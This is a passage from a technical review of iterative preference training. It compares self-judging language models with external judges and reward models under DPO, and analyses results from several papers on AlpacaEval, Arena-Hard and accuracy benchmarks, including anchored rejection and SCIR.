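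### Why fresh answers can help

The DPO loss for a pair compares only its two answers, so it does not depend on where the rest of the probability goes. Suppose a model gives a good answer 10% of the time, a vague one 60% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time, and that every training pair prefers the good answer to the vague one. Training might change these probabilities to 54%, 36% and 10%, or to 30%, 20% and 50%. The good answer is 1.5 times as probable as the vague one in both cases, so the loss is the same, although in the second case the model is wrong half the time.

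A fixed set of pairs cannot correct this, because the wrong answer never appears in it. If the model writes new answers, half of them will be wrong and the labeller can rate them lower, so the labels cover the mistakes the model currently makes.

Tang and colleagues found that the winning answers in their dataset became less probable during training in all their runs, with the largest drop in the offline ones. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar, Singh and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with DPO, and both the chosen and the rejected answers lost probability. The lost probability went to answers outside the dataset, which may be better or worse. With a larger model and pairs that differed more clearly, the chosen answers became more probable.

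Tajwar and colleagues also tested when fresh samples matter, using artificial rewards based on answer length. When the reward favoured very short answers, which the starting model rarely gave, fresher samples led to faster learning and better results. DPO on the model's own current answers also beat offline DPO. When the reward favoured answers of average length, which the model already gave often, freshness made little difference. Most of these tests kept the total amount of sampled data fixed and changed only how often the model sampled, so extra data can't explain the result.

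On this account, fresh answers matter most when training has to change the model a lot. If the starting model already gives the preferred kind of answer often, pairs sampled at the start remain relevant, so fresh answers matter less.

### When a model's own answers do not help

Some models learn more from other models' answers than from their own. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds each. Each round used either the model's own answers or answers from an existing dataset, UltraFeedback, and they tested every combination. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

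| Source of answers | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT only) | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Dataset | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Dataset, then dataset | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Dataset, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then dataset | 36.4% | about 22% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

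Llama 3 always gained more from its own answers. Zephyr did better with the dataset at first and with its own answers later. Phi-2 hardly changed, and the small differences between its scores could be due to chance.

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. A model first needs diverse answers to learn roughly what the labeller prefers, and later needs high-quality answers to refine that. The explanation fits Zephyr, which had no earlier preference training. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a similar split. A Mistral 7B model with only supervised fine-tuning learned more from the answers of Qwen2.5 72B, a much stronger model, than from its own. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, whose developers had already tuned them to follow instructions, learned more from their own. A weak model may write too few good answers to choose from, even with a better labeller.

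The kind of task may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that on-policy answers help mostly on tasks with a correct answer, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended ones. Lanchantin and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with refreshing adding about 30 points on AlpacaEval and about 5 on Math500. The results may differ partly because the comparisons use different kinds of off-policy answers. Answers from another model differ from a model's own in style and quality, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues' offline answers came from an earlier version of the same model.

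Training on on-policy answers can make a model worse if the labels are unsuitable. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that answers questions about images, on its own answers. When they chose pairs by whether the final answer was correct, its average score on three benchmarks fell from 81.1 to 75.8. With the same starting model and training recipe, the average rose to 82.7 when a judge instead scored each answer against a checklist written for that question. Labels based on correctness are not always harmful, since they helped in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs. Perhaps a model can more easily reach the right answer after misreading an image than after making a mistake in mathematics.

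### Updating the reference model and training for longer

Yu and colleagues also tested the effect of updating the reference model. They trained on one set of preference pairs, either in a single stage or in three stages with a third of the data in each. After each stage, the latest model became the reference. The three-stage model scored 61.0 on their own benchmark, compared with 59.3 for the single-stage model. Both runs used the same pairs, so fresher answers or extra data cannot explain the difference.

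The gain of 1.7 points is small, and nearly all of it came from questions that require reasoning. Before training, the model had scored 52.4 when instructed to answer concisely, so a single stage produced about 80% of the total improvement. Yu and colleagues think the updates make the implicit reward more accurate. By the formula above, the updates might instead just loosen the penalty. A penalty strength of 0.5 worked best of those they tried, which is some evidence against this second explanation. A single-stage run on the same pairs with a weaker penalty would test it more directly.

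More training without fresh answers seems to achieve little. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a second round on the dataset added 0.1 points to Llama 3, 3.0 to Zephyr and 0.5 to Phi-2. Tang and colleagues trained some of their offline models for five times as many steps as the online ones, but the offline models still did worse. Longer offline training can also reduce performance. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the win rate of offline DPO on a summarisation task dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving.

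| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues: online against shuffled data | When the model saw each pair | Pairs, labels, reference model | Online clearly better on three of four datasets |
| Lanchantin and colleagues: refresh every 10 steps against never | Freshness of answers, possibly the reference model | Reward model, prompts, maximum number of steps | +28 points on AlpacaEval |
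| Sun and colleagues: Llama 3, second round on own answers against dataset | Source of answers | Labeller, number of rounds, model at the start of the round | +13 points on AlpacaEval |
| Sun and colleagues: Llama 3, two rounds on the dataset against one | Amount of training | Labeller, source of answers | +0.1 points on AlpacaEval |
| Yu and colleagues: three stages against one | Updates of the reference model | Pairs, labels, total amount of data | +1.7 points on their own benchmark |

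The rows use different models and benchmarks, so their results can't be combined to show how much each of the three ingredients contributes to any one gain. Still, for models that already follow instructions well, fresh answers seem to matter most.

### How much the labeller still matters

Some labellers are more useful than others, even when the answers are freshly sampled. Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of three models from one Google family, by sampling two answers at each step and asking another model which was better. The reference model stayed fixed. With PaLM 2-L, the largest of the three, as the external judge, human raters preferred online DPO on 64% of summaries and offline DPO on 8%. The offline labels came from humans, so this comparison changed the labeller as well as the answers.

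Guo and colleagues then kept the online procedure and changed only the judge's size. A separate model, Gemini Pro, compared the resulting summaries with those of other models.

| External judge | Win rate against the SFT model | Win rate against offline DPO with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% |

The smallest judge is the closest of the three to a self-judge because it was the same size as the model being trained. Its labels were good enough to improve greatly on the starting model, but training on fresh answers did not make up for the difference between its labels and human ones. If the gains come from iteration, any adequate labeller should do, which explains the first column more easily than the second. The same judge did better on a different task, helpfulness, where the larger PaLM 2-S, trained with its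 labels, beat offline DPO in 59% of comparisons. A judge can therefore be useful to a model stronger than itself.

The labeller also affects answer length. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3's answers grew by 29% over two rounds of DPO on its own answers with PairRM as the labeller, so answers can grow this much without a self-judge. Repeated DPO does not always lengthen answers, though. When Guo and colleagues told their judge to prefer helpful and very short answers, average length fell to about 40 tokens, compared with about 120 when the judge looked only for helpfulness. Human raters gave the short answers 3.26 out of 5, slightly above the starting model's 3.19. Much of the growth in Yuan and colleagues' experiment may therefore come from what their self-judge rewarded.

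A fixed labeller can become less accurate as the model in training moves away from the answers the labeller learned to judge, a weakness that an improving self-judge might avoid. This happened to the preference model in Tang and colleagues' online runs, and win rates eventually fell as well. Guo and colleagues may have seen the same problem when they replaced PaLM 2-L with a reward model trained on AI preferences. The model trained this way won less than 30% of its comparisons with the one that PaLM 2-L had judged directly. But PaLM 2-L was also fixed, and the win rate of the model it judged kept rising over some 12,000 steps, so a strong enough judge may remain useful for a long time without updates.

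## Swapping in an external judge on Llama 3.1 8B

Experiments with fixed labellers show that repeated DPO can work without a self-judge, but not how a self-judge compares with an external judge in the same loop. Wang and colleagues made that comparison in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They ran the standard loop on Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds with each of three judges: the model itself, and the 6-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of AutoJ, an off-the-shelf model built to evaluate answers. All three runs started from the same fine-tuned model.

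### Results with the three judges

| Measure | Judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Self-judge | 8.73% | 13.29% | 17.00% | 17.54% | 19.92% |
| | AutoJ-6B | 8.73% | 16.28% | 18.15% | 19.64% | 20.95% |
| | AutoJ-13B | 8.73% | 14.59% | 19.42% | 21.43% | 19.59% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Self-judge | 5.96% | 10.99% | 15.71% | 17.08% | 19.69% |
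| | AutoJ-6B | 5.96% | 14.84% | 19.13% | 20.50% | 22.36% |
| | AutoJ-13B | 5.96% | 14.31% | 22.80% | 28.07% | 28.94% |
| Arena-Hard | Self-judge | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| | AutoJ-6B | 6.3 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| | AutoJ-13B | 6.3 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 13.8 |

Subtracting the starting scores gives the total gain with each judge. The last two columns divide the self-judge's gain by the external judge's.

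| Measure | Gain, self-judge | Gain, AutoJ-6B | Gain, AutoJ-13B | Self-judge relative to 6B | Self-judge relative to 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 11.19 | 12.22 | 10.86 | 92% | 103% |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 13.73 | 16.40 | 22.98 | 84% | 60% |
| Arena-Hard | 2.5 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 68% | 33% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 133% | 110% |

The self-judge did about as well as either external judge on length-controlled win rate, but AutoJ-13B was far ahead on raw win rate and further ahead on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues concluded that self-judging may have no advantage over a stronger reward model. Their chart of the swap shows only raw win rates and Arena-Hard scores, the two measures on which AutoJ-13B did best.

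Some of these differences are too small to interpret. For a win rate near 20% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the standard error is at most about 1.4 points, so the difference between two runs has a standard error of up to 2 points, before counting variation between training runs. The length-controlled differences after round 4, 1.03 points in favour of AutoJ-6B over the self-judge and 0.33 in favour of the self-judge over AutoJ-13B, could easily be chance, but AutoJ-13B's lead of 9.25 points in raw win rate is too large to be easily explained that way. On Arena-Hard, the self-judge's score of 8.8 has a 95% interval of ±1.3 points, which includes AutoJ-6B's 10.0 but not AutoJ-13B's 13.8. The self-judge's small lead on MT-Bench is based on only 80 questions.

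Answer length probably explains much of the disagreement between the measures. In the self-judge's run, average AlpacaEval answers grew from 1,324 to 1,882 characters, still slightly shorter than the baseline's, and the raw and length-controlled win rates ended up almost equal. Wang and colleagues give no lengths for the AutoJ runs, but AutoJ-13B's final raw win rate was 9 points above its length-controlled one, which would be expected if its answers had become much longer than the baseline's. In its last round, the raw rate rose by 0.9 points while the length-controlled rate fell by 1.8. Arena-Hard scores also tend to rise with length, so they can't establish whether AutoJ-13B taught the model to write better answers or mostly longer ones.

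The first round gives the cleanest comparison, because all three judges scored answers from the same model. In later rounds, each judge scored answers from a model trained on that judge's labels. After round 1, the length-controlled gain with the self-judge was 60% of the gain with AutoJ-6B and 78% of the gain with AutoJ-13B. The self-judge then partly caught up, adding 6.6 points over the remaining rounds, compared with 4.7 and 5.0 for the external judges. The self-judge may have improved, but the pattern could also be due to chance or to early gains leaving less room for later ones. On raw win rate, however, AutoJ-13B's lead over the self-judge grew from 3.3 to 9.3 points.

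Wang and colleagues repeated the swap in their own variant of the loop, which takes some answers from earlier and later versions of the model. The self-judged run finished with a length-controlled win rate of 27.94%, compared with 22.30% for AutoJ-6B and 19.87% for AutoJ-13B. AutoJ-13B again had the highest raw win rate, at 35.40% against 29.44% for the self-judged run. Between the AutoJ-13B run's two rounds, its length-controlled rate fell 6.7 points while its raw rate rose 4.1.

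### Other differences between the judges

Replacing the self-judge with AutoJ also replaced a judge that changes every round with a fixed one. The experiment has no run with a frozen self-judge, which would have separated the effect of updating the judge from the effect of using a different model. Wang and colleagues also don't report the judges' pairwise accuracy or how many pairs each judge produced. AutoJ-13B may have been a better judge, or it may have given fewer ties and so produced more training data.

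The self-judge also learned to score largely from stronger models in the GPT-4 family. For the seed judging data, Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples from UltraFeedback whose answers had widely varying scores. They had GPT-4o evaluate the answers and kept 1,871 examples in which its ordering matched the original ratings. They describe those ratings as human, but GPT-4 annotated UltraFeedback, as Shen, Wang and colleagues note in *AIPO* (2024).

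GPT-4o helped train the self-judge and was also the evaluator on all three benchmarks. If the self-judge picked up some of GPT-4o's preferences from the filtered examples, the benchmarks would favour it over AutoJ for reasons that have little to do with self-judging, which could partly explain the near parity. The swap also covers only one base model, with one run per judge. An external judge might have a larger advantage when the base model judges poorly.

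### Judge swaps in other training setups

Shen and colleagues swapped judges in a smaller experiment on Mistral-7B-Instruct, with a single round of DPO. The model answered 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and three different judges ranked the answers.

| Judge | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judge | 21.0% | 22.5% | 14.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, with the same judging prompt | 20.5% | 19.6% | 13.9 |
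| PairRM | 23.9% | 25% | 18.8 |

Mixtral, a larger model from the same developer, was no better than the self-judge, so size alone evidently does not make a judge more useful than the model itself. PairRM, which was built specifically to rank answers, was better on every measure, though its 2.9-point lead with length control is not far outside sampling error. The experiment ran for only one round, so it cannot show whether the self-judge would have improved.

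More recently, in *IterSynth*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer difficult questions by searching the web, using a judge to score each step of the search against a list of criteria. The choice of judge seemed to matter little. They tried two versions of Gemini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, and the final average over five benchmarks stayed within one point of the main result, 50.7%.

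But this training uses reinforcement learning, rather than the DPO on preference pairs used in the self-rewarding loop. The model attempts each question eight times and is trained to make steps with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for a step is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, plus half the judge's score for that step. Most of the improvement came from rewarding correct answers, which raised the average from 44.1% to 48.9% without a judge. Adding the judge's scores raised it another 1.8 points, but only when Wu and colleagues compared planning steps and summarising steps separately. When they pooled them, the average with the judge was 47.2%, lower than without one.

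The judge contributes only 1.8 points, so a better or worse one can't change the result much, though a one-point difference is more than half of that contribution. The four judges also gave similar average scores to a sample of 200 outputs, between 3.45 and 3.54 out of 5, but they may have ranked the outputs differently. All four were external models, so the experiment doesn't show how a self-judge would have done. It mainly shows that a training signal based on correct answers can make the choice of judge less important.

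### Rejected answers from the initial model

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, changing the source of the rejected answers had a larger effect than changing the judge, after controlling for length. In their method, called anchored rejection, the current model and the initial fine-tuned model each write seven answers to every prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen. The chosen answer is the current model's highest-scoring one, and the rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of all fourteen.

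After four rounds, the model had a length-controlled win rate of 25.73%, a raw win rate of 29.06% and an Arena-Hard score of 13.4. The table compares each change with the standard loop's results after the same number of rounds.

| Change to the standard loop | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJ-6B as judge | +1.03 | +2.67 | +1.2 |
| AutoJ-13B as judge | −0.33 | +9.25 | +5.0 |
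| Self-judge kept, anchored rejection added | +5.81 | +9.37 | +4.6 |

On raw win rate and Arena-Hard, anchoring and the switch to AutoJ-13B helped about equally. Only anchoring also helped with length control.

Anchoring makes the self-judge choose the worst of fourteen answers instead of seven, so some of the benefit could come from the wider choice. The first round gives a rough idea of how much, because the initial and current models are still identical and anchoring only adds seven more samples from the same model. Anchoring's length-controlled advantage over the standard loop was 1.1 points in that round, then 4.0, 7.2 and 5.8 points as the current model moved away from the initial one. Taking answers from the older model therefore seems to matter more than the extra samples, although an early advantage could also build up over later rounds.

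The full method, which also takes chosen answers from the temporary, further-trained model, finished only 2.2 points above anchoring alone with length control and 0.4 points without. It took two rounds, but each round trains two models. The paper's tables also list two different values for the full method's length-controlled rate after its first round, 20.48% and 24.08%, so a two-point difference deserves little weight.

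Anchoring poses a problem for the iteration explanation, which credits training on fresh samples. By round 4, a rejected answer can come from a model that is three rounds out of date, yet using these older answers improved the results. However, the chosen answers were still fresh and every round started from the latest model, so freshness may matter mainly for the chosen answer. The offline runs of Tang and colleagues and of Lanchantin and colleagues can't test this, because both answers were old in those runs.

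In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence that rejected answers need not come from the model in training. They used DPO to train Qwen2.5 models to write code, with GPT-4o's correct programs as chosen answers and incorrect programs as rejected ones. For a 14-billion-parameter model, they gradually replaced rejected programs from a model of the same size with programs from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The share of correct solutions after training rose from 59.73% to 63.28%.

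They then kept the source of the rejected programs fixed and varied only how probable the programs were under the reference model. The programs compared for each prompt passed the same fraction of tests and had similar lengths. With programs from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on less probable ones gave 63.14%, compared with 61.88% for more probable ones. So an equally bad answer can be more useful as the rejected one if the reference model is less likely to generate it. The chosen answers here came from a much stronger model and the labels from running the code, so the effect may differ in size in a self-rewarding loop.

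### Similar answers and the shrinking gradient

Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit of anchoring to the growing similarity of chosen and rejected answers in the standard loop, where the model's worst answers improve along with its best. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair shows why similarity could slow training:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(\nabla \log p(y_w)-\nabla \log p(y_l)\big)$$

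Here $\Delta$ is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ is the pair's weight. The last factor directs the update towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. If both answers would change the model's parameters in nearly the same way, the two terms in this factor almost cancel.

A language model's log-probability for an answer is a sum over its tokens, each predicted from the ones before it. If two answers share their first 90 tokens, those 90 terms are identical and cancel in the difference between the two log-probabilities, so the model can learn only from the later tokens.

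Wang and colleagues extend the idea to answers that use different words but have similar internal representations, $h_w$ and $h_l$. Their proof that the gradient fades rests on the bound

$$\|\nabla \log p(y_w)-\nabla \log p(y_l)\| \le C\,\|h_w-h_l\|,$$

where $C$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes between the two representations. As the representations converge, the right-hand side goes to zero, provided that $C$ does not grow. The proof treats the link between an answer and its representation as smooth and one-to-one, which is an idealisation for text made of discrete tokens. They also argue that $\Delta$ is close to zero when a round begins, but that is true of any DPO round.

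They reported the similarity of the answers and the gap between their scores, but not the size of the gradient. The last round of the standard loop still added 2.4 points with length control and 2.6 without, which suggests that the training signal had weakened rather than vanished.

Shen and colleagues also noticed the similarity but drew nearly the opposite conclusion about the gradient. Chosen and rejected answers had a sentence similarity score of 0.86 when Mistral-7B-Instruct had written both and 0.64 when they came from UltraFeedback. They suspect that forcing a model to separate two similar and highly probable answers makes the gradient too large and so leads to long, uninformative answers. They did not measure the gradient either. In the same experiments, training on the model's own, more similar answers reached a length-controlled win rate of 23.7%, compared with 20.8% for the dataset's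 answers, with PairRM ranking both. Similarity may slow training in later rounds, but in a single round any harm it did was smaller than the benefit of using the model's own answers.

Anchoring might also work by making the self-judge's task easier. Two answers from the same model can be almost equally good, so a judge will often rank them wrongly, but it is easier to rank an answer from the current model against one from a much weaker earlier version. In that case, some of the information in the label comes from knowing which version wrote each answer, because the newer answer is usually better regardless of the judge's verdict. Wang and colleagues did not include a run that paired a random current answer with a random initial one and always preferred the current answer, which would show how much the self-judge adds.

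### SPIN and fine-tuning on top-rated answers

Two simpler methods did poorly on the same Llama model. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) also runs DPO over several rounds, but the chosen answer always comes from a dataset and the rejected one from the current model, so it needs no judge. Wang and colleagues added SPIN-Fair, in which the self-judge picks the worst of the model's answers as the rejected one. The third method replaces DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the answers that the self-judge rated highest.

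| Method | Length-controlled, start | Length-controlled, best round | Length-controlled, round 4 | Arena-Hard, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 8.73% | 8.93% | 8.93% | 4.7 |
| SPIN-Fair | 8.73% | 9.82% | 9.82% | 4.7 |
| Fine-tuning on top-rated answers | 8.73% | 9.58% | 6.63% | 4.5 |
| Standard self-rewarding loop | 8.73% | 19.92% | 19.92% | 8.8 |

Four rounds of DPO with fresh rejected answers were therefore not enough to produce the gain. SPIN-Fair differs from the standard loop only in taking its chosen answers from the dataset instead of the model's own samples, and the standard loop gained about ten times as much. This fits the idea that fresh chosen answers matter more than fresh rejected ones. It also fits the judging explanation, because the self-judge selects the chosen answer in the standard loop but not in SPIN-Fair. A loop that picked the chosen answer at random from the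 current model's samples would distinguish between these explanations.

The starting model may also have had little left to learn from the dataset answers, because it had already trained on 5,000 examples from the same collection. Sun and colleagues did use dataset answers to improve a model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, but both answers in each of their pairs came from the dataset. When only the chosen answer comes from the dataset, DPO can reduce its loss by learning superficial differences between the dataset's style and the model's.

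Fine-tuning on the self-judge's favourite answers improved Llama 3.1 8B by less than one point at best, and by round 4 the model was worse than at the start. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on answers with a perfect score did not help. The standard loop also trains on the self-judge's favourites, so its advantage must come from the rejected answers and the way DPO uses them. Experiments on mathematical reasoning in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) suggest a reason. Fine-tuning on chosen answers alone raised the probability of both chosen and rejected answers, and the two stayed close. Adding DPO to this kind of fine-tuning raised the probability of the chosen answers and lowered that of the rejected ones.

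## External rewards for models that judge poorly

On Llama 3.1 8B, a self-judge roughly matched two external judges after correction for length, but it had learned to score from examples that GPT-4o helped select. Two other studies compared self-generated labels with external ones for models that judge much less reliably. Zhou and colleagues used Mistral 7B with a prompted self-judge. *CREAM*, by Wang, He and colleagues (2024; not the team behind *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*), used Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Its main runs had no prompted judge and ranked answers by the implicit reward.

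### Mistral 7B with a self-judge at chance

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 6,000 instruction examples and then ran three rounds of DPO with different labellers. One run used the self-judge, one the implicit reward, and one an external reward model, Skywork-Reward-8B. In each of these runs, they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of four answers as preference data. The fourth run used their own method, self-consistent internal rewards (SCIR).

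| Labeller | Length-controlled win rate, start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Raw win rate, start and round 3 | Answer length in characters, start and round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judge | 10.65% | 12.58% | 11.37% | 10.74% | 6.35%, 7.22% | 965, 1,192 |
| Implicit reward | 10.66% | 10.43% | 12.52% | 14.15% | 6.35%, 11.43% | 952, 1,390 |
| Skywork | 10.18% | 12.09% | 14.09% | 15.91% | 5.89%, 10.68% | 945, 1,291 |
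| SCIR | 10.81% | 14.51% | 18.49% | 24.92% | 5.96%, 23.85% | 953, 1,941 |

The starting scores give a rough idea of the noise. All four starting models had trained on the same instruction examples and none had been through DPO, so they should score about the same, but they range from 10.18% to 10.81%. The self-judge's net gain of 0.09 points is far smaller than this 0.63-point spread, while Skywork's gain of 5.73 points is nine times the spread. The spread probably understates the noise because it leaves out variation from the three rounds of DPO. But even with a standard error of up to 1.7 points from the choice of AlpacaEval prompts, the final gap of 5.17 points between the two runs is unlikely to be chance. MT-Bench is less informative because the starting models differ by 0.29 points and the Skywork run gained only 0.39.

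After one round, the self-judge and Skywork runs had both gained 1.9 points. The self-judge run then lost almost all of that gain, while the Skywork run gained about another 1.9 points in each later round.

The self-judge's low accuracy may explain this result. Zhou and colleagues tested it on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known better answers in chat, safety and reasoning. Leaving out ties, it picked the better answer about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports 92.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, but notes that high scores on this benchmark may reflect overfitting. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists scores between 60.3 and 73.1 for the same model on six other tests of judging. A successor of the same size averages 85.8 over all seven tests, compared with 70.1 for the original, so a better external judge might have raised the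 win rate further.

The self-judge looks just as bad on Mistral's own answers, which RewardBench doesn't contain. In every round, the self-judge and the implicit reward disagreed on 48% to 52% of preference pairs. This was true even of pairs the model had just trained on, where the implicit reward usually reproduces the previous round's labels. The updated self-judge therefore agreed with its predecessor's labels only about half the time. Ties may inflate the disagreement somewhat, since a judge that scores two answers equally has no preference to compare.

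With labels this poor, the self-judge's run comes close to a random-label control. After three rounds of training on fresh samples, the model ended where it began, whereas informative labels produced a clear gain under nearly the same recipe. The runs also differed in that only the self-judge's starting model had trained on judging examples (2,000, with scores from Llama 3 70B Instruct), and ties left the self-judge's run with about 9% fewer pairs. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the five-point gap.

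Mistral-7B-Instruct, which its developer had already tuned to follow instructions, judged a little better, scoring about 60% on RewardBench. Even so, its length-controlled win rate rose in the first round and then fell back, while its answers kept getting longer. Zhou and colleagues did not try Skywork as the judge for this model, so it is unknown whether an external judge would have kept the first round's gain.

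### How SCIR works and what else it changed

SCIR uses no external labels during the loop, yet on Mistral 7B it gained 14.1 length-controlled points, about two and a half times as much as the Skywork run. It is based on the idea that a label is more trustworthy when the model's prompted judgment and its implicit reward agree on it.

In each round, the model writes four answers to a prompt and two of them, picked at random, form an unlabelled pair. At every training step, the current model then estimates in two ways how likely it is that the first answer is better. The implicit reward gives one probability through the Bradley-Terry formula. For the other, the model reads both answers under a judging prompt, and the method takes the probability it assigns to naming the first one. This second estimate is an average over two prompt wordings and both orders of the answers, which reduces the judge's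 sensitivity to either. The loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}},$$

where $a$ is 1 if the two signals prefer the same answer and 0 if they don't. The consistency term pulls each signal towards the other, but only if the other is confident, with a probability above 0.7 for one of the answers. It also rewards confident predictions, because two signals that always said 50% would agree perfectly and be useless.

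Suppose the prompted judge gives the first answer an 80% chance of being better and the implicit reward gives it 60%. Both favour the first answer, so DPO trains the model to prefer it, and the consistency term pulls the implicit reward up towards 80%. If the implicit reward had instead given the first answer 40%, the two signals would disagree and the pair would drop out of the DPO loss. The consistency term would still pull the implicit reward towards 80%, making the model more likely to produce the first answer relative to the second.

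Labels can be more accurate where the judge and the implicit reward agree, provided both are better than chance and make different mistakes. If each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 52% of pairs and are right on 69% of those. If the judge is right only 50% of the time, accuracy on the agreed pairs is 60%, no better than the implicit reward alone. On RewardBench, Zhou and colleagues found higher accuracy where the two signals agreed, both for models from the standard loop and for SCIR. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, that accuracy rose over the rounds with SCIR and fell in the standard loop.

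However, SCIR differs from the other runs in much more than its labeller.

| Part of the loop | Self-judge and Skywork runs | SCIR |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing rule | Highest- and lowest-scoring of four answers | Two of the four at random |
| Labels | Fixed before training in each round | Recomputed at every training step |
| Pairs in the DPO loss | All pairs without a tie | Only pairs on which both signals agree |
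| Judging format | One answer at a time (self-judge only) | Two answers side by side, under four prompts |
| Length | No correction | A penalty on longer answers, from round 3 |
| Reference model for DPO | The model at the start of the round | That model or the original Mistral 7B, whichever sets the stricter target |

DPO trains the model to favour the chosen answer more strongly than the reference model does. In the last row, SCIR uses, for each pair, whichever of two reference models already favours the chosen answer more, so the model being trained must favour that answer even more strongly before the loss becomes small.

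SCIR's length penalty subtracts an amount proportional to an answer's length from the judge's preference for that answer. The penalty cannot explain why SCIR beat the Skywork run, because for Mistral 7B it began only in the third round, and by then SCIR had already reached 18.49%, above the Skywork run's final score. However, SCIR's answers doubled in length, so some of its gain may still come from a length effect that the AlpacaEval correction misses.

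Zhou and colleagues tested each component by repeating the third round without it. The complete method raised the length-controlled rate from 18.49% to 24.92%.

| Component left out of round 3 | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 24.92% |
| Consistency term | 22.69% |
| Relabelling at every step and agreement filter | 22.43% |
| Multiple judging prompts | 23.84% |
| Length penalty | 23.44% |
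| Choice between reference models | 23.58% |

No single component was essential in that round. The worst reduced run still kept 61% of the round's gain, and the reduced runs differed from the full method by about the sampling error. But every reduced run started from a model that had already trained with the full method for two rounds, so the table gives little evidence about which components produced the first eight points.

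SCIR is good evidence that a model can improve on its own signals even if it judges poorly, but much weaker evidence that those signals are better than Skywork's. A run that combined Skywork's labels with random pairs, the stricter reference model and the length penalty would have made the comparison fairer. Part of SCIR's signal, the implicit reward, reflects how training has changed the model's probabilities, so it isn't a judgment in the ordinary sense. Used alone, the implicit reward gained 3.5 points, while the self-judge gained nothing.

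### Implicit and external rewards on Llama 2 and Llama 3

Wang and colleagues measured correct answers instead of win rates on five tests: ARC-Easy, the harder ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA, GSM8K, and SIQA, a set of questions about social situations. After fine-tuning each model on about 3,400 human-written examples, they ran two rounds of DPO with five sampled answers per prompt. The 21,000 prompts included the training questions from all five tests.

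They expected models of this size to judge poorly when prompted, so they replaced the self-judge with the implicit reward, measured against the original model. In the first round, the current model has had only supervised fine-tuning, so the reward favours answers that fine-tuning made more likely. Computing this reward doesn't require the model to assess whether an answer is correct.

The external run, which the paper calls "Oracle", used InternLM2, a separately trained reward model. Wang and colleagues also gave it the correct answers to the training questions.

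| Average accuracy on five tests | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, implicit reward | 49.35% | 48.00% | 40.08% |
| Llama 2 7B, CREAM | 49.35% | 48.83% | 50.51% |
| Llama 2 7B, external reward and correct answers | 49.35% | 58.86% | 59.35% |
| Llama 3 8B, implicit reward | 80.24% | 80.99% | 80.71% |
| Llama 3 8B, CREAM | 80.24% | 81.72% | 83.37% |
| Llama 3 8B, external reward and correct answers | 80.24% | 83.09% | 82.12% |

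Llama 2 gained 10.0 points when the loop used external labels and lost 9.3 when it used the model's own. Both runs used fresh samples and repeated DPO, so those alone can't explain the improvement.

However, the size of the gap doesn't reliably show how much self-judging hurts performance. A labeller that knows the correct answers has information that neither the model nor an ordinary reward model has, and the tests contain the same kinds of questions as the training prompts, so Wang and colleagues describe the external run as an upper bound. Without a run that used InternLM2 alone, we can't tell how much of the 10 points came from the reward model. The correct answers also helped more on some tests than others, with Llama 2 gaining 14 points on OpenBookQA but less than 6 on GSM8K.

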